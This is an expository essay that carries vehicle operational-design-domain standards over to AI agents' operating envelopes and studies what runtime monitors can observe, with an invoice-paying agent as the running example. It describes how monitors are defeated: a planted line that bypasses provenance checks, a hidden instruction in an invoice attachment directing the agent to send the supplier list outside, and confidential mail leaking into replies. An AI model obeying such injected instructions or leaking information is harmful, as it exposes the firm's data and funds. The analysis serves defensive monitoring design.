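# Measurable and observable attributes in the operating envelopes of AI agents

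## What vehicle standards require of an operating domain attribute

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system. The manufacturer vouches for the system only under those conditions. A shuttle pod's ODD may be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway chauffeur system's may be four-lane divided motorways in dry weather. Both examples come from *OpenODD*, a concept paper in which ASAM, an association of carmakers and suppliers, develops a machine-readable format for ODDs. Each condition is an attribute, such as road type or rainfall in millimetres per hour, and has a set of possible values.

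An AI agent is a program built around a language model that browses the web, sends messages, spends money or runs code on a person's behalf. Like an automated vehicle, it works well under some conditions and badly under others. Its developer can list the good conditions, and that list is the agent's operating envelope, the counterpart of a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Some of its attributes are measurable, as rainfall is for a vehicle. For instance, software can read the size of a payment before the money moves. But no instrument measures the reliability of a web page, the intent of a user or the sensitivity of a request, which also bear on whether the agent should act.

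Vehicle engineers expect an attribute's author to state it objectively, and they expect the vehicle to be able to determine the attribute's value while driving. Whether an agent's envelope could meet the same expectations depends on exactly what they are, and the vehicle documents differ on this more than they appear to.

### The ODD and the domains around it

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that also defines its levels of driving automation. A level 5 system can drive anywhere, so its ODD has no limits. The international standard on ODDs, ISO 34503, therefore applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, at which the system does the driving but only under certain conditions.

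The published edition, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), defines three related terms. An operational domain is any set of operating conditions, whether or not a particular vehicle can handle them. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where someone intends to deploy the vehicle. The current operational domain is the set of conditions immediately around the vehicle at a given moment.

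ASAM illustrates the difference by comparing the conditions in a city with those a vehicle can handle. The city's description includes dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and excludes only lorries. The manufacturer's description of the vehicle includes light and medium traffic, sun and rain, and excludes cyclists. In ISO's terms, the city's description is a target operational domain and the manufacturer's is an ODD. Because the city's description contains conditions that the ODD lacks, the vehicle may not drive itself there. People can work this out from the two descriptions months before the vehicle arrives, but someone or something has to establish the current operational domain while the vehicle is moving.

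ISO concedes in clause 5 that no ODD definition will in practice list every attribute or occurrence that a vehicle meets. It concludes that whoever writes the ODD has to define the boundary objectively, and that the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses that boundary.

### ISO 34503, clause by clause

ISO released a draft of the standard for voting in the summer of 2022 and published the final edition in August 2023. The draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), has the same structure as the final edition, and clauses 7.2, 8.1 and 12.6 keep their numbers. But the committee retitled 7.2 from "Monitoring ODD" to "Monitoring ODD attributes" and rewrote several definitions. All quotations from clauses 7.2 and 8.1 come from the draft, and the final wording may differ.

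Under clause 7.2, a vehicle that is driving "shall be aware of the near real-time ODD attributes' values", so that it can compare current conditions with its ODD. The result determines whether it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe state, or calls on a human to take over. The clause also requires whoever writes the ODD to define attributes "in such a way to allow awareness on the part of the ADS" (the automated driving system). If the vehicle cannot sense a listed attribute, either the vehicle needs a new sensor or the author has to choose a different attribute.

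The examples in 7.2 show how much this awareness can involve. A vehicle may have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, so the permitted value of one attribute depends on the value of another. A manufacturer may allow up to two minutes of heavy rain, in which case a single reading is not enough and the vehicle has to track how long the rain has lasted. The vehicle also needs to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to respond. ISO relaxes the requirement only during trials, when a human safety operator or a dispatcher may monitor the attributes instead of the vehicle.

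Clause 8.1 of the draft covers the scale used to measure an attribute. For every attribute, "the specifier shall provide the objective measurement", and users who add their own attributes may introduce units for them. The clause does not specify who takes the measurement or when. A rain gauge read the next morning would therefore satisfy 8.1 but would be useless for 7.2.

Clause 12.6, titled "Objective boundaries" in both editions, is one of the rules on the format of an ODD. Clause 5 gives the rationale for it, which is that the list of attributes is always incomplete, so at least the edge of the ODD has to be unambiguous. In clause 7.1, ISO also wants ODDs defined objectively so that users and engineers do not misunderstand each other. That sentence was in a note in the draft, and ISO moved it into the body of the final text. In the draft's example of sufficient detail, if a vehicle can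 handle only light rain, its ODD has to include the figure of less than 2.5 mm per hour and not just the word "rainfall".

The standard's scope seems to conflict with this requirement. Both editions exclude "the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes" and the basic test procedures for those attributes. Yet the draft of 7.2 uses "shall", ISO's term for a binding requirement, to require monitoring by the vehicle. One possible explanation is that 7.2 governs how people write ODDs and leaves the quality of monitoring to other documents. That would explain why the clause doesn't define "near real-time" in seconds or set a tolerance for wrong rainfall readings. It doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the opening sentence of 7.2 places the duty on the driving system, not on the person writing the ODD. Still, as far as ISO 34503 is concerned, a manufacturer could write an exemplary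 ODD for a vehicle with a mediocre rain sensor.

### OpenODD and the binary boundary

The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM) wants computers to process ODDs, especially in simulation, so it needs more precision than ISO does. Its concept paper calls for specifications that are "measurable and verifiable" in the attributes they cover. The paper distinguishes attributes, which are either in or out of an ODD, from the parameters that quantify them. For example, rain is an attribute, and rainfall rate in millimetres per hour is one of its parameters. Most of the attributes come from PAS 1883, a British Standards Institution taxonomy, which states that such a list can never be exhaustive.

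Whatever attributes an author picks, the ODD's boundary must be binary, so the language has to classify even uncertain or fuzzy situations as inside or outside. ASAM allows probability and uncertainty only as optional additions. One of the future users whose needs it collected is a development engineer who wants clear criteria for detecting, at runtime, that the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its ODD. A binary boundary partly meets this need. The engineer can tell whether rain at 2.6 mm/h is inside the ODD, but not how the vehicle should determine that rain is falling at that rate.

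Numbers do not guarantee a clean boundary either. ASAM's list of parameters, following a lexicon from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, defines light rain as below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain as 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h, and heavy rain as anything above that. Sample definitions elsewhere in the same paper, which only illustrate syntax, define light rain as under 5 mm/h with droplets smaller than 1 mm, and heavy rain as over 5 mm/h with droplets larger than 1 mm. Under these samples, rain of 6 mm/h with 0.8 mm droplets would be neither light nor heavy, even though rate and droplet size each have a unit and an instrument to measure them.

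### UN Regulation No. 185

ISO standards are voluntary, but their counterpart, UN Regulation No. 185 on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is to be binding. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. Under a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as legally adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object.

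The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation explained that it relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and the monitoring and reporting of vehicles in service. His remarks appear in the session reports collected in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that archives the negotiating papers. A working list on the same site includes "ODD description taxonomy" among the items that the first versions leave for later, so regulators have not yet settled on a common set of attributes or scales.

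The regulation will be accompanied by a guidance document that includes a part on operation outside the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document was still a draft in September 2026, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027. Negotiators have proposed replacing the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises. "Violation" suggests that somebody did wrong, but the conditions can also go unmet because the weather changed. The failure must still be detected, and the new phrase doesn't specify how. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would extend the links between parts of an ODD in the safety case to "attributes and their respective values". ISO's separate speed limits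 for dry and wet weather are an example of such a link.

In effect, the manufacturer chooses the attributes and must then persuade an approval authority that the vehicle is safe with them. Driver assistance systems, which never replace the driver according to the legal text on EUR-Lex, come under a separate rule for conditions they cannot recognise.

### Shakeri's formal account

Shakeri (2024) expresses these ideas mathematically in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, partly because the vocabulary irritates him. ISO calls its list of attributes an ODD taxonomy, but he argues that it is a taxonomy of the operational domain, since an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever an engineer alters the sensors.

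In his account each attribute A has a data type, the set of values it can take. Road type takes the values motorway, regional and rural; the presence of a pedestrian is true or false; speed is a real number. An interpretation I assigns every attribute a value at a time t and a location (x, y). A statement compares an attribute with a fixed value, for example "speed is less than 60 km/h", and is true or false once the interpretation has supplied the speed. A specification is a single statement or several joined by "and" (∧), and an author may negate any part of it (¬). The current operational domain, COD for short, is the tuple of all attribute values at the vehicle's present time and place. Monitoring then amounts to evaluating the specification on that tuple:

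COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec(COD) = true

Shakeri's own example is a system for motorways, without pedestrians, up to a speed of 60 km/h. Even this short phrase shows why he distrusts ordinary language. He formalises "up to" as "less than", so a vehicle doing exactly 60 km/h is inside the ODD by the sentence and outside it by the formula. Keeping his speed limit and adding ISO's threshold for light rain, with R for the rainfall rate in mm/h and v for the speed in km/h, gives

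Spec = (R < 2.5) ∧ (v < 60)

A few readings show how a monitor would apply it.

| Rainfall rate (mm/h) | Speed (km/h) | R < 2.5 | v < 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 55 | true | true | inside |
| 3.0 | 55 | false | true | outside |
| 1.8 | 64 | true | false | outside |
| no reading | 64 | unknown | false | outside |
| no reading | 55 | unknown | true | undetermined |

In the second row the vehicle has to fall back, because it cannot stop the rain. In the third it can return to its ODD by slowing down. The last two rows go beyond Shakeri's evaluation, which returns only true or false and so needs a value for every relevant attribute. Without a rain reading, the vehicle can still establish that it is outside its ODD, because one false statement about another attribute makes the whole conjunction false, but it cannot establish that it is inside.

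Richer conditions fit the scheme up to a point. Shakeri leaves conditional statements for later work, but negation and conjunction are already enough for ISO's rule of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the wet:

(v ≤ 70) ∧ ¬((R > 0) ∧ ¬(v ≤ 40))

The evaluation covers a single instant, so it cannot handle the allowance of two minutes of heavy rain. Shakeri lists such time intervals as future work.

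The values in the tuple could be either sensor readings or the actual conditions. Shakeri defines monitoring over the current operational domain as measured by the vehicle's sensors, while ISO's final definition concerns the conditions that actually exist around the vehicle. If rain falls at 3.0 mm/h but the sensor reads 1.8, the vehicle has left its ODD by ISO's definition, yet its monitor still returns "true". The equivalence between being in the ODD and satisfying the specification is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurate the readings are. Shakeri acknowledges that measurement techniques remain largely unstandardised and that future methods will have to deal with measurement errors.

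### Attributes that a specification leaves out

A vehicle may be unable to measure some attributes. Shakeri's example is smoke in the air, which a vehicle cannot register without the right detector. Another vehicle may ignore smoke for a better reason, which is that its sensors still work in it. Neither vehicle's specification would mention smoke, so the two would look the same.

A reader therefore needs a rule for interpreting attributes that a specification doesn't mention. The basic rule, which Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, is that all values of an unmentioned attribute are allowed. If the specification doesn't mention road types, for example, the system can operate on every type of road. This rule is correct for the vehicle that is unaffected by smoke, but it wrongly permits the vehicle that cannot detect smoke to operate in it.

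The rain example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the vehicle has no rain sensor, and its engineers remove the rain attribute to comply with clause 7.2. This removes the condition that made the specification safe and leaves only v < 60. The monitor can now observe every attribute in the specification, so it never returns "undetermined". On the permissive reading, however, the ODD has grown to include driving at 55 km/h in a cloudburst.

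ASAM recommends the opposite default, a restrictive reading in which anything the author has not mentioned lies outside the ODD. A blank restrictive specification therefore allows nothing, whereas a blank permissive one allows everything in the underlying list of attributes, including traffic lanes 1.5 metres wide, which no ordinary car could use. If somebody later adds "cloudburst" to the list's types of rain, a permissive ODD includes it automatically and a restrictive one excludes it. ASAM cites an argument from MUSICC, a British scenario-catalogue project, that only the restrictive reading agrees with SAE's definition, because nobody can have designed a system specifically for a feature they did not foresee.

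Clause 7.1 of ISO's draft requires an author who names an attribute at a high level to make sure that all its predefined sub-attributes are also within the ODD, including those the text never mentions. An ODD that lists only "rainfall" therefore includes the heaviest category of rain.

The restrictive reading is clearly safer for a document, but it helps the vehicle less. If rain is outside the ODD because nobody mentioned it, the vehicle must not drive itself in rain, so it has to detect when rain begins. If it has no sensor that can do this, the restrictive reading does not help it.

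### Measurable, observable, verifiable

Words such as "objective", "aware" and "verifiable" appear close together in these documents but cover three different properties, and an attribute can have any of them without the others.

| Property | Meaning | Where it appears | Example of an attribute without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | A defined scale or test exists by which different people would assign the same value | Clause 8.1 of the ISO draft; ASAM | "Heavy fog", with no visibility in metres attached |
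| Observable at runtime | The system can work out the value from what it receives while operating, in time to act on it | Clause 7.2 of the ISO draft | Smoke, for a vehicle with no smoke detector |
| Verifiable by others | Someone other than the operator can check independently, then or later, what the value was | ASAM; the safety case under UN Regulation No. 185 | Spray from a passing lorry, of which nobody kept a record |

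ASAM gives the example of a speed limit in heavy fog, provided that heavy fog is well defined. Without that definition, the attribute could still be observable in a limited sense, since a camera system could compute a fog score many times a second and brake whenever the score passed some threshold. But two manufacturers' scores would not be comparable, so a regulator would learn little from the fact that both of their ODDs excluded fog.

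A rain gauge read the next morning is the reverse case. It gives a figure in agreed units that anyone can check, but too late for the vehicle to use. The figure can still help people assess the vehicle's behaviour afterwards. ASAM lists the need of a data scientist to determine whether an occurrence lay within the ODD, in order to judge whether the vehicle behaved as specified. An approval authority that examines reports from vehicles in service has much the same need. For both, a value that arrives a day late is as good as an immediate one, provided it does not come only from the system under examination.

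Vehicle engineers can often treat three questions as one: whether an attribute is well defined, whether the system can observe it before acting, and whether someone else can check it afterwards. Most of their attributes are physical quantities with established units and independent instruments, so the open question is usually whether to pay for another sensor. The size of an agent's payment also meets all three conditions, because it is a sum in a known currency, the software can read it before the transfer, and the bank has its own record. A user's intent may fail any of them. Two reviewers may disagree about what the user meant, the agent may receive nothing that would settle the question before it has to act, and an auditor who reads the log later may have no better evidence than the agent had.

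## What an agent's runtime can read, infer or not tell apart

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent the routine work of its accounts department. The agent reads the firm's email, checks invoices against orders and pays suppliers. Staff can also send it requests, such as "please pay the attached today". The firm wants the agent to act alone on ordinary requests from its own staff and to ask a person about everything else. Someone has to turn "ordinary requests from its own staff" into a list of attributes.

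The language model inside the agent never touches the bank account. The runtime, which is the software around the model, passes it the emails, carries out its tool calls and can block them. A monitor is the component that decides, while the agent is working, whether current conditions lie inside the envelope. It has nothing to go on except what the runtime receives:

- messages and attachments, with their sender addresses
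- each tool call, its arguments (such as the amount and the payee's account number) and its result
- the credentials with which a user signed in
- the time on the clock
- running totals that the runtime keeps, such as the sum spent so far today

The runtime can read some attributes straight from this material and has to infer others. For a few, the material contains no answer.

| Candidate attribute | What the runtime has | Status |
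|---|---|---|
| Size of the payment | The amount in the payment call | Read |
| Total paid today | Its own running sum | Read |
| Payee's account is on the approved list | The account number and the list | Read |
| Invoice repeats an earlier one in different words | The text of both | Inferred |
| Request touches a confidential matter | The text of the request and the files it mentions | Inferred |
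| Goods on the invoice arrived | The supplier's statement that they did | Not settled |
| The person using the manager's account is the manager | A valid password | Not settled |
| The sender means to defraud the firm | The words of the request | Not settled |

An attribute's place in this table can change. If the firm connects the warehouse's delivery log to the runtime, the runtime can read whether the goods arrived. It can't read an attribute that nobody records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran formal monitors over recorded agent runs from public test suites. One of their rules requires an approval before any payment. A monitor could check this with just a record of approvals, but AgentDojo, the suite with the banking tasks, doesn't have one. The rule therefore fired on payments simply because they were payments, as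 a list of keywords would have.

A value the runtime can read may still be false. For example, the account number on an invoice is whatever the sender typed. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a simple check of provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from. One planted line defeated the check on 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the provenance to the lookup that produced the value stopped the attack.

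Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, rank agent monitors by how much they can observe. The lowest cannot observe the agent's state. Higher ones add an approximation of the user's intent, labels for purpose and information flow, provenance, consent and delegated authority. They ranked six published safeguards on this scale from their designs, without running the code, and counted how many of eight classes of failure each could catch. Asking a human to approve each tool call could catch none, a system called CaMeL could catch five, and the two best could each catch seven.

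### Hidden states and identical records

In control engineering, a system is observable if its outputs over time, together with any known inputs, determine its internal state. Rudolf Kálmán, a Hungarian-American engineer, introduced this concept for linear systems.

A car travels along a straight road at constant speed. Its state is its position p and speed v, and each second p increases by v. If the only sensor reads position, the difference between two readings a second apart gives the speed, so the state is observable. If the only sensor reads speed, no number of readings can determine the position, because a car that starts at 0 metres and one that starts at 500 metres produce the same readings when both travel at 20 metres per second.

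An engineer can test whether a linear system is observable using two matrices, A for how the state changes at each step and C for which part of the state the sensor reads. The engineer stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, up to as many blocks as the state has components. The system is observable exactly when the rank of the stack equals that number. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank 2. The speed sensor gives (0, 1) twice, which has rank 1, so the system is not observable from speed alone.

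The rank test cannot be applied to the invoice agent because nobody has a matrix for a finance manager's intentions. But the agent has the same problem as the speed sensor, because two different states produce the same output.

An agent's runtime cannot tell two requests apart if they produce identical records, even when only one is inside the operating envelope. Suppose the agent receives a message from the finance manager's account asking it to pay a £4,800 invoice to a haulier that joined the supplier list last month. The request is inside the envelope if the manager wrote it, but outside if someone who had stolen the manager's password sent the same words at the same time. A monitor that receives the same record in both cases must treat them alike, so it either lets the thief get paid or blocks the manager. A more capable model would not help, because it would receive the same record,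 and neither would a random choice, because it would flag both requests with equal probability.

In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) works through the same problem using toy systems whose errors the observer cannot see. In one system, every run looks the same whether or not an error has occurred, so no monitor can detect it. In another, a visible signal follows each error two steps later. In a third, the signal always comes eventually, but the delay has no limit. Bollig proves that a monitor can detect every error within D steps, without false alarms, unless some faulty run looks the same as a fault-free run until D steps after the error.

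For the invoice agent, D is the time before the money leaves. The real manager may well find the strange message in the sent folder the following week, which makes the hijacking detectable in Bollig's third sense. An auditor could still use that observation, but it would come too late for the envelope to act on.

### How often a monitor has to be wrong

One pair of identical records rules out a perfect monitor. The firm might accept an imperfect one if such pairs were rare, so it needs to know how much the two sets of records overlap.

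A monitor's miss rate is the share of outside conditions that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of inside conditions that it flags. The total variation distance (TV) is a standard measure of how much the distributions of records from inside and outside conditions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of records. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they have no records in common.

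The bound follows in two lines. Let F be the set of records that a monitor flags. Its false alarm rate is P_in(F) and its miss rate is 1 − P_out(F), so

miss rate + false alarm rate = 1 − [P_out(F) − P_in(F)] ≥ 1 − TV

because the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the equivalent statement for any monitor that reads a single run: the average of its success rates on clean and on violating runs is at most ½ + ½ TV. The inequality is a classical one and holds at any level of capability.

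Suppose the invoice agent's records fall into three kinds, with these invented frequencies.

| Kind of request | From real staff (inside) | From hijacked accounts (outside) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours, routine wording | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Evening or weekend | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Office hours, marked urgent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The distance is half the sum of the last column, or 0.2, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. A monitor that flags only urgent requests misses 70% of the hijackers' messages and stops 10% of the staff's. If it also flags evening and weekend requests, it misses 40% and stops 40%. Both monitors reach the minimum of 0.8, so the choice between them depends on how much each kind of error harms the firm. A monitor that never flags anything misses all of the hijackers' messages and stops none of the staff's, for a total of 1, which is only slightly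 worse.

A patient hijacker can make these numbers worse by using the old mail in a stolen account to copy how and when its owner writes. If hijackers mark fewer messages urgent and their frequencies move to 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, the distance falls to 0.05 and the error rates add up to at least 0.95. If they match the staff exactly, the minimum rises to 1, which a monitor can achieve by flagging at random. Hijackers can adapt to a monitor, whereas rain does not adapt to a car's sensor, so an error rate measured on last year's hijackers may not hold for this year's.

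A thief can imitate the hour and tone of a genuine message, but he has to name an account from which he can collect the money. If the runtime also records whether the firm has paid that account before, the distance will probably grow again, and extra data can never reduce it.

Discarding data can make two situations impossible to tell apart. If the monitor in the example used only the clock, the first and third kinds of request would merge, both distributions would become 0.7 and 0.3, and the distance would be zero. Monitors routinely discard data to keep the number of cases manageable. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces everything an agent's monitor receives to a short list of yes-or-no statements chosen by domain experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then uses past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to stay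 safe. This monitor cannot distinguish two situations that match on every statement, even if the raw data would have separated them.

Xu also warns against reading too much into the identical pair. For any single record, one can imagine a compliant system and a violating system that would both produce it. But the two may produce it at different rates, and a monitor can use any difference.

### Rare misuse

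When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose hijackers send 1 in 10,000 requests, and a monitor detects 95% of those and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. Its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 0.06, far lower than any monitor could achieve in the example above.

| Out of 1,000,000 requests | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 95 |
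| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 100 cases, less than 1% of its flags would be correct at the same false alarm rate. For half the flags to be correct at 95% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Whether 0.94% is acceptable depends on what the firm does after a flag. If its staff send the agent 200 requests a day, the monitor raises about two false alarms a day, and a real hijacker's request arrives every 50 days on average. Making two phone calls a day to confirm a payment may be reasonable, but freezing an employee's account twice a day would not be. Even though most flags are false, a flag is still informative because it raises the probability of misuse from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106.

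Measured rates can be much worse. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. On the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%. Neither result is far from guessing, since the miss and false-alarm rates add up to 0.82 for banking and 0.95 for travel, and guessing would give 1. If 1 in 10,000 runs involved misuse, about one banking flag in 8,100 would be correct. The sample was small, with only 123 harmless runs across all four sets of tasks, and the records did not include approvals. The rules had little more than the type of action to go on, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend them for sorting cases for human review, not for blocking.

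### Defining intent, reliability and sensitivity

Calculating a detection rate, such as 95%, requires knowing which requests were misuse. An engineer can check a car's rain sensor by placing a more accurate gauge beside it and counting how often the two disagree. There is no more accurate gauge for intent, reliability or sensitivity, and people may not agree on what it would measure.

Social scientists call an attribute that nobody can observe directly a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast a person's height with their socioeconomic status. Each height reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings converges on the true height. Even measuring height requires a decision about whether to include shoes. Researchers can't measure socioeconomic status directly, so they infer it from income, education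 or occupation through a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the observable quantities relate to the construct. The simplest model uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status.

The proxy itself can be inaccurate. Jacobs and Wallach cite a British benefits system that added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Repeating such a measurement does not reveal the error, because it is the same each time. Likewise, a classifier that gives one email similar scores ten times is consistent, but it may still be measuring the wrong thing.

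Whether a monitor can check intent depends on how intent is defined. In the scheme of Pandey and colleagues, a request satisfies the intent condition if the agent's actions stay within the user's task. A monitor can check this reasonably well by comparing each action with the task. But the thief's task is to pay an invoice, so an agent that pays it satisfies the condition. A firm that wanted "intent" to exclude fraud would need a different definition and different evidence.

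"Reliability" is no clearer, since it could mean that a supplier's emails are usually accurate, that this particular invoice is correct, or that the sender is honest. An honest supplier can still send a wrong invoice, and a fraudster can copy a correct invoice and change only the account number.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels between such a word and a number. The background concept is everything people might mean by the word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, such as a classifier or guidelines for human raters. The measurements are what the instrument produces.

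For the invoice agent, the background concept might be "sensitive request". One systematised version would be a request whose answer reveals a named person's pay, health or bank details to anyone outside the accounts team. The instrument could be a program that searches each outgoing reply for such details and checks the recipient's address.

Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. In two widely used tests for stereotypes, for instance, the definitions were so loose that paid raters had to decide for themselves questions such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A developer who prompts a language model to rate the sensitivity of each request from 1 to 10 makes the same jump. The model always returns a number, but if a second model returns a different one, the developer cannot tell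 which is wrong.

Without agreed labels, validation has to draw on several kinds of evidence. A sensitivity score should agree with other instruments that people trust (convergent validity) and should not merely track something else, such as the size of the payment (discriminant validity). It should predict related events, such as which disclosures lead to complaints (predictive validity), and its definition should cover the important cases (content validity). The definition above would lack content validity if the firm's most sensitive secret were a planned takeover. Wallach and colleagues also include the consequences of measuring. For example, if the agent holds back every request that mentions illness, employees on sick leave will wait longer for their money.

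The finance director and the staff representatives may still disagree about whether salary bands are sensitive at all, and a more accurate classifier would not settle the question. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values and that people should debate them in those terms, because those most affected can hardly take part in a debate about formulas.

Defining an attribute more narrowly can also make it easier to observe. The runtime can nearly read whether a reply contains a bank account number, but it can only infer whether a request is sensitive in the everyday sense. The narrower attribute leaves out everything else that is sensitive.

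### Conditions that one run cannot settle

No monitor that watches a single run can check every condition, even with clear definitions and complete records. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that mechanisms that follow a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. Whether a run violates a safety property depends on that run alone. The violation happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

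"Never pay an account that is not on the approved list" is a rule of this kind, but "Every valid invoice gets paid eventually" is not, because an unpaid invoice may still be paid later. If the firm requires payment within 30 days, a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the agent, because the days pass anyway. Schneider makes this point about time limits on access to a shared resource.

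Detecting a violation is a weaker requirement than preventing one, and theorists call a property monitorable if detection is possible in principle. The classic definition covers only safety properties, according to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019). In Bollig's wider definition, a monitor outputs true, false or "?", and a property is monitorable if, at every point, the run could still continue in a way that produces true or false. "The supplier eventually confirms receipt" qualifies, because a confirmation would make it true. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives "every request is acknowledged" as an example that does not qualify. No record is long enough to settle it, because any pending request may still be acknowledged and the next one may not be.

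Most envelope attributes describe the present, but an author may include a promise about the future, such as "A person reviews every payment afterwards". The runtime cannot verify this promise when the agent is about to pay, because the review has not happened yet and no data available at that moment can show that it will.

A runtime also cannot tell from a single run whether information influenced what the agent did. Suppose the agent may read the finance director's confidential mail but must not let it affect what suppliers learn. A supplier asks when its invoice will be paid, and the agent offers the 28th, which is within the agreed terms. If the agent would have offered the 14th had the mail not mentioned a cash shortage, it has leaked the shortage. Detecting the leak would require comparing this run with one that did not take place.

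Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect this kind of violation, because each run complies with the rule when taken alone. All six safeguards on their ladder miss this eighth class of failure. They also tested nine language models as judges of a scheduling assistant that offered different slots depending on a confidential appointment. When the models judged each action separately, eight never blocked a step in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in three of the 30. When they saw both runs side by side, eight caught the leak every time, and the other caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

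Comparing two runs can't fully establish whether there is a leak, because a real agent's answers vary by chance. It might offer the 14th in one run and the 28th in the other for no other reason. A firm could estimate how likely a leak is from many runs under each condition, but Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs gives certainty for every possible agent. The firm could collect these runs in an offline audit, but hardly in the moment before a reply goes out.

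Before the reply is sent, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule about something it can read. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This rule is a safety property, and if the file is the only secret, it prevents the program's messages from leaking it. For the invoice agent, the readable attribute would be "has opened the director's mail in this session". The monitor would then never miss this kind of leak, but it would also block every later reply to a supplier, even those the mail had not influenced.

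## The case for including only attributes the runtime can read

The rule about the finance director's mail replaces a condition that nobody can check in time (whether the mail influenced a reply) with one that the runtime can read (whether the agent has opened the mail). On the strict view of operating envelopes, an author must replace every attribute that the runtime cannot read with a readable one that serves the same purpose. Clause 7.2 of the ISO draft contains a similar provision for vehicle engineers whose sensors cannot detect a listed attribute.

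Suppose the firm's envelope includes the condition "the sender is honest". The runtime never receives a value for this condition, so the condition can never trigger the fallback. If a fraudulent payment goes out, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent had left its envelope. The developer can also blame any loss on a dishonest sender, so no accident would count against the claim that the agent is safe inside its envelope.

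The argument about the fallback is the strongest, because auditing and falsification can wait for evidence that turns up after the money has left.

People who build security software for agents come closest to holding the strict view in practice. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an attacker can cause anything a user's prompt can. If that is right, telling the model to pay only honest suppliers offers little protection, because the same model has to follow the instruction. The limits need to be in software outside the model, and that software needs definite values to check.

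### Rules over tool calls

A small policy for the invoice agent could use three values that the runtime can read. L is the list of approved supplier accounts, and S is the list of staff addresses. The runtime sets a flag, u, to true once the agent opens anything from outside the firm in the current session.

- Reading mail and invoices: always allow.
- Paying an amount to an account: allow if the account is in L and the amount is under £500.
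- Sending a message: allow if the recipient is in S or u is false.
- Anything else: block, and ask a person.

The agent opens an email from a stationer with an invoice for £120, which sets u to true. It proposes to pay the invoice. The attachment also contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's supplier list to an outside address, and the agent proposes to do that too.

| Step | Pay £120 to the stationer | Send the supplier list outside |
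|---|---|---|
| Rule that applies | Payments | Messages |
| First condition | Account is in L: true | Recipient is in S: false |
| Second condition | 120 < 500: true | u is false: false |
| Combined | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| Result | The runtime pays | The runtime blocks the message and asks a person |

The runtime never establishes that the hidden line was hostile. It would also have blocked a polite note telling the stationer to expect the money on Friday. The £4,800 request from the finance manager's account exceeds the limit, so it now goes to a person whether the manager or a thief wrote it.

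*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces policies of this form. It checks each tool call because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and a tool name with typed arguments has a structure that the model's reasoning lacks. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule matches.

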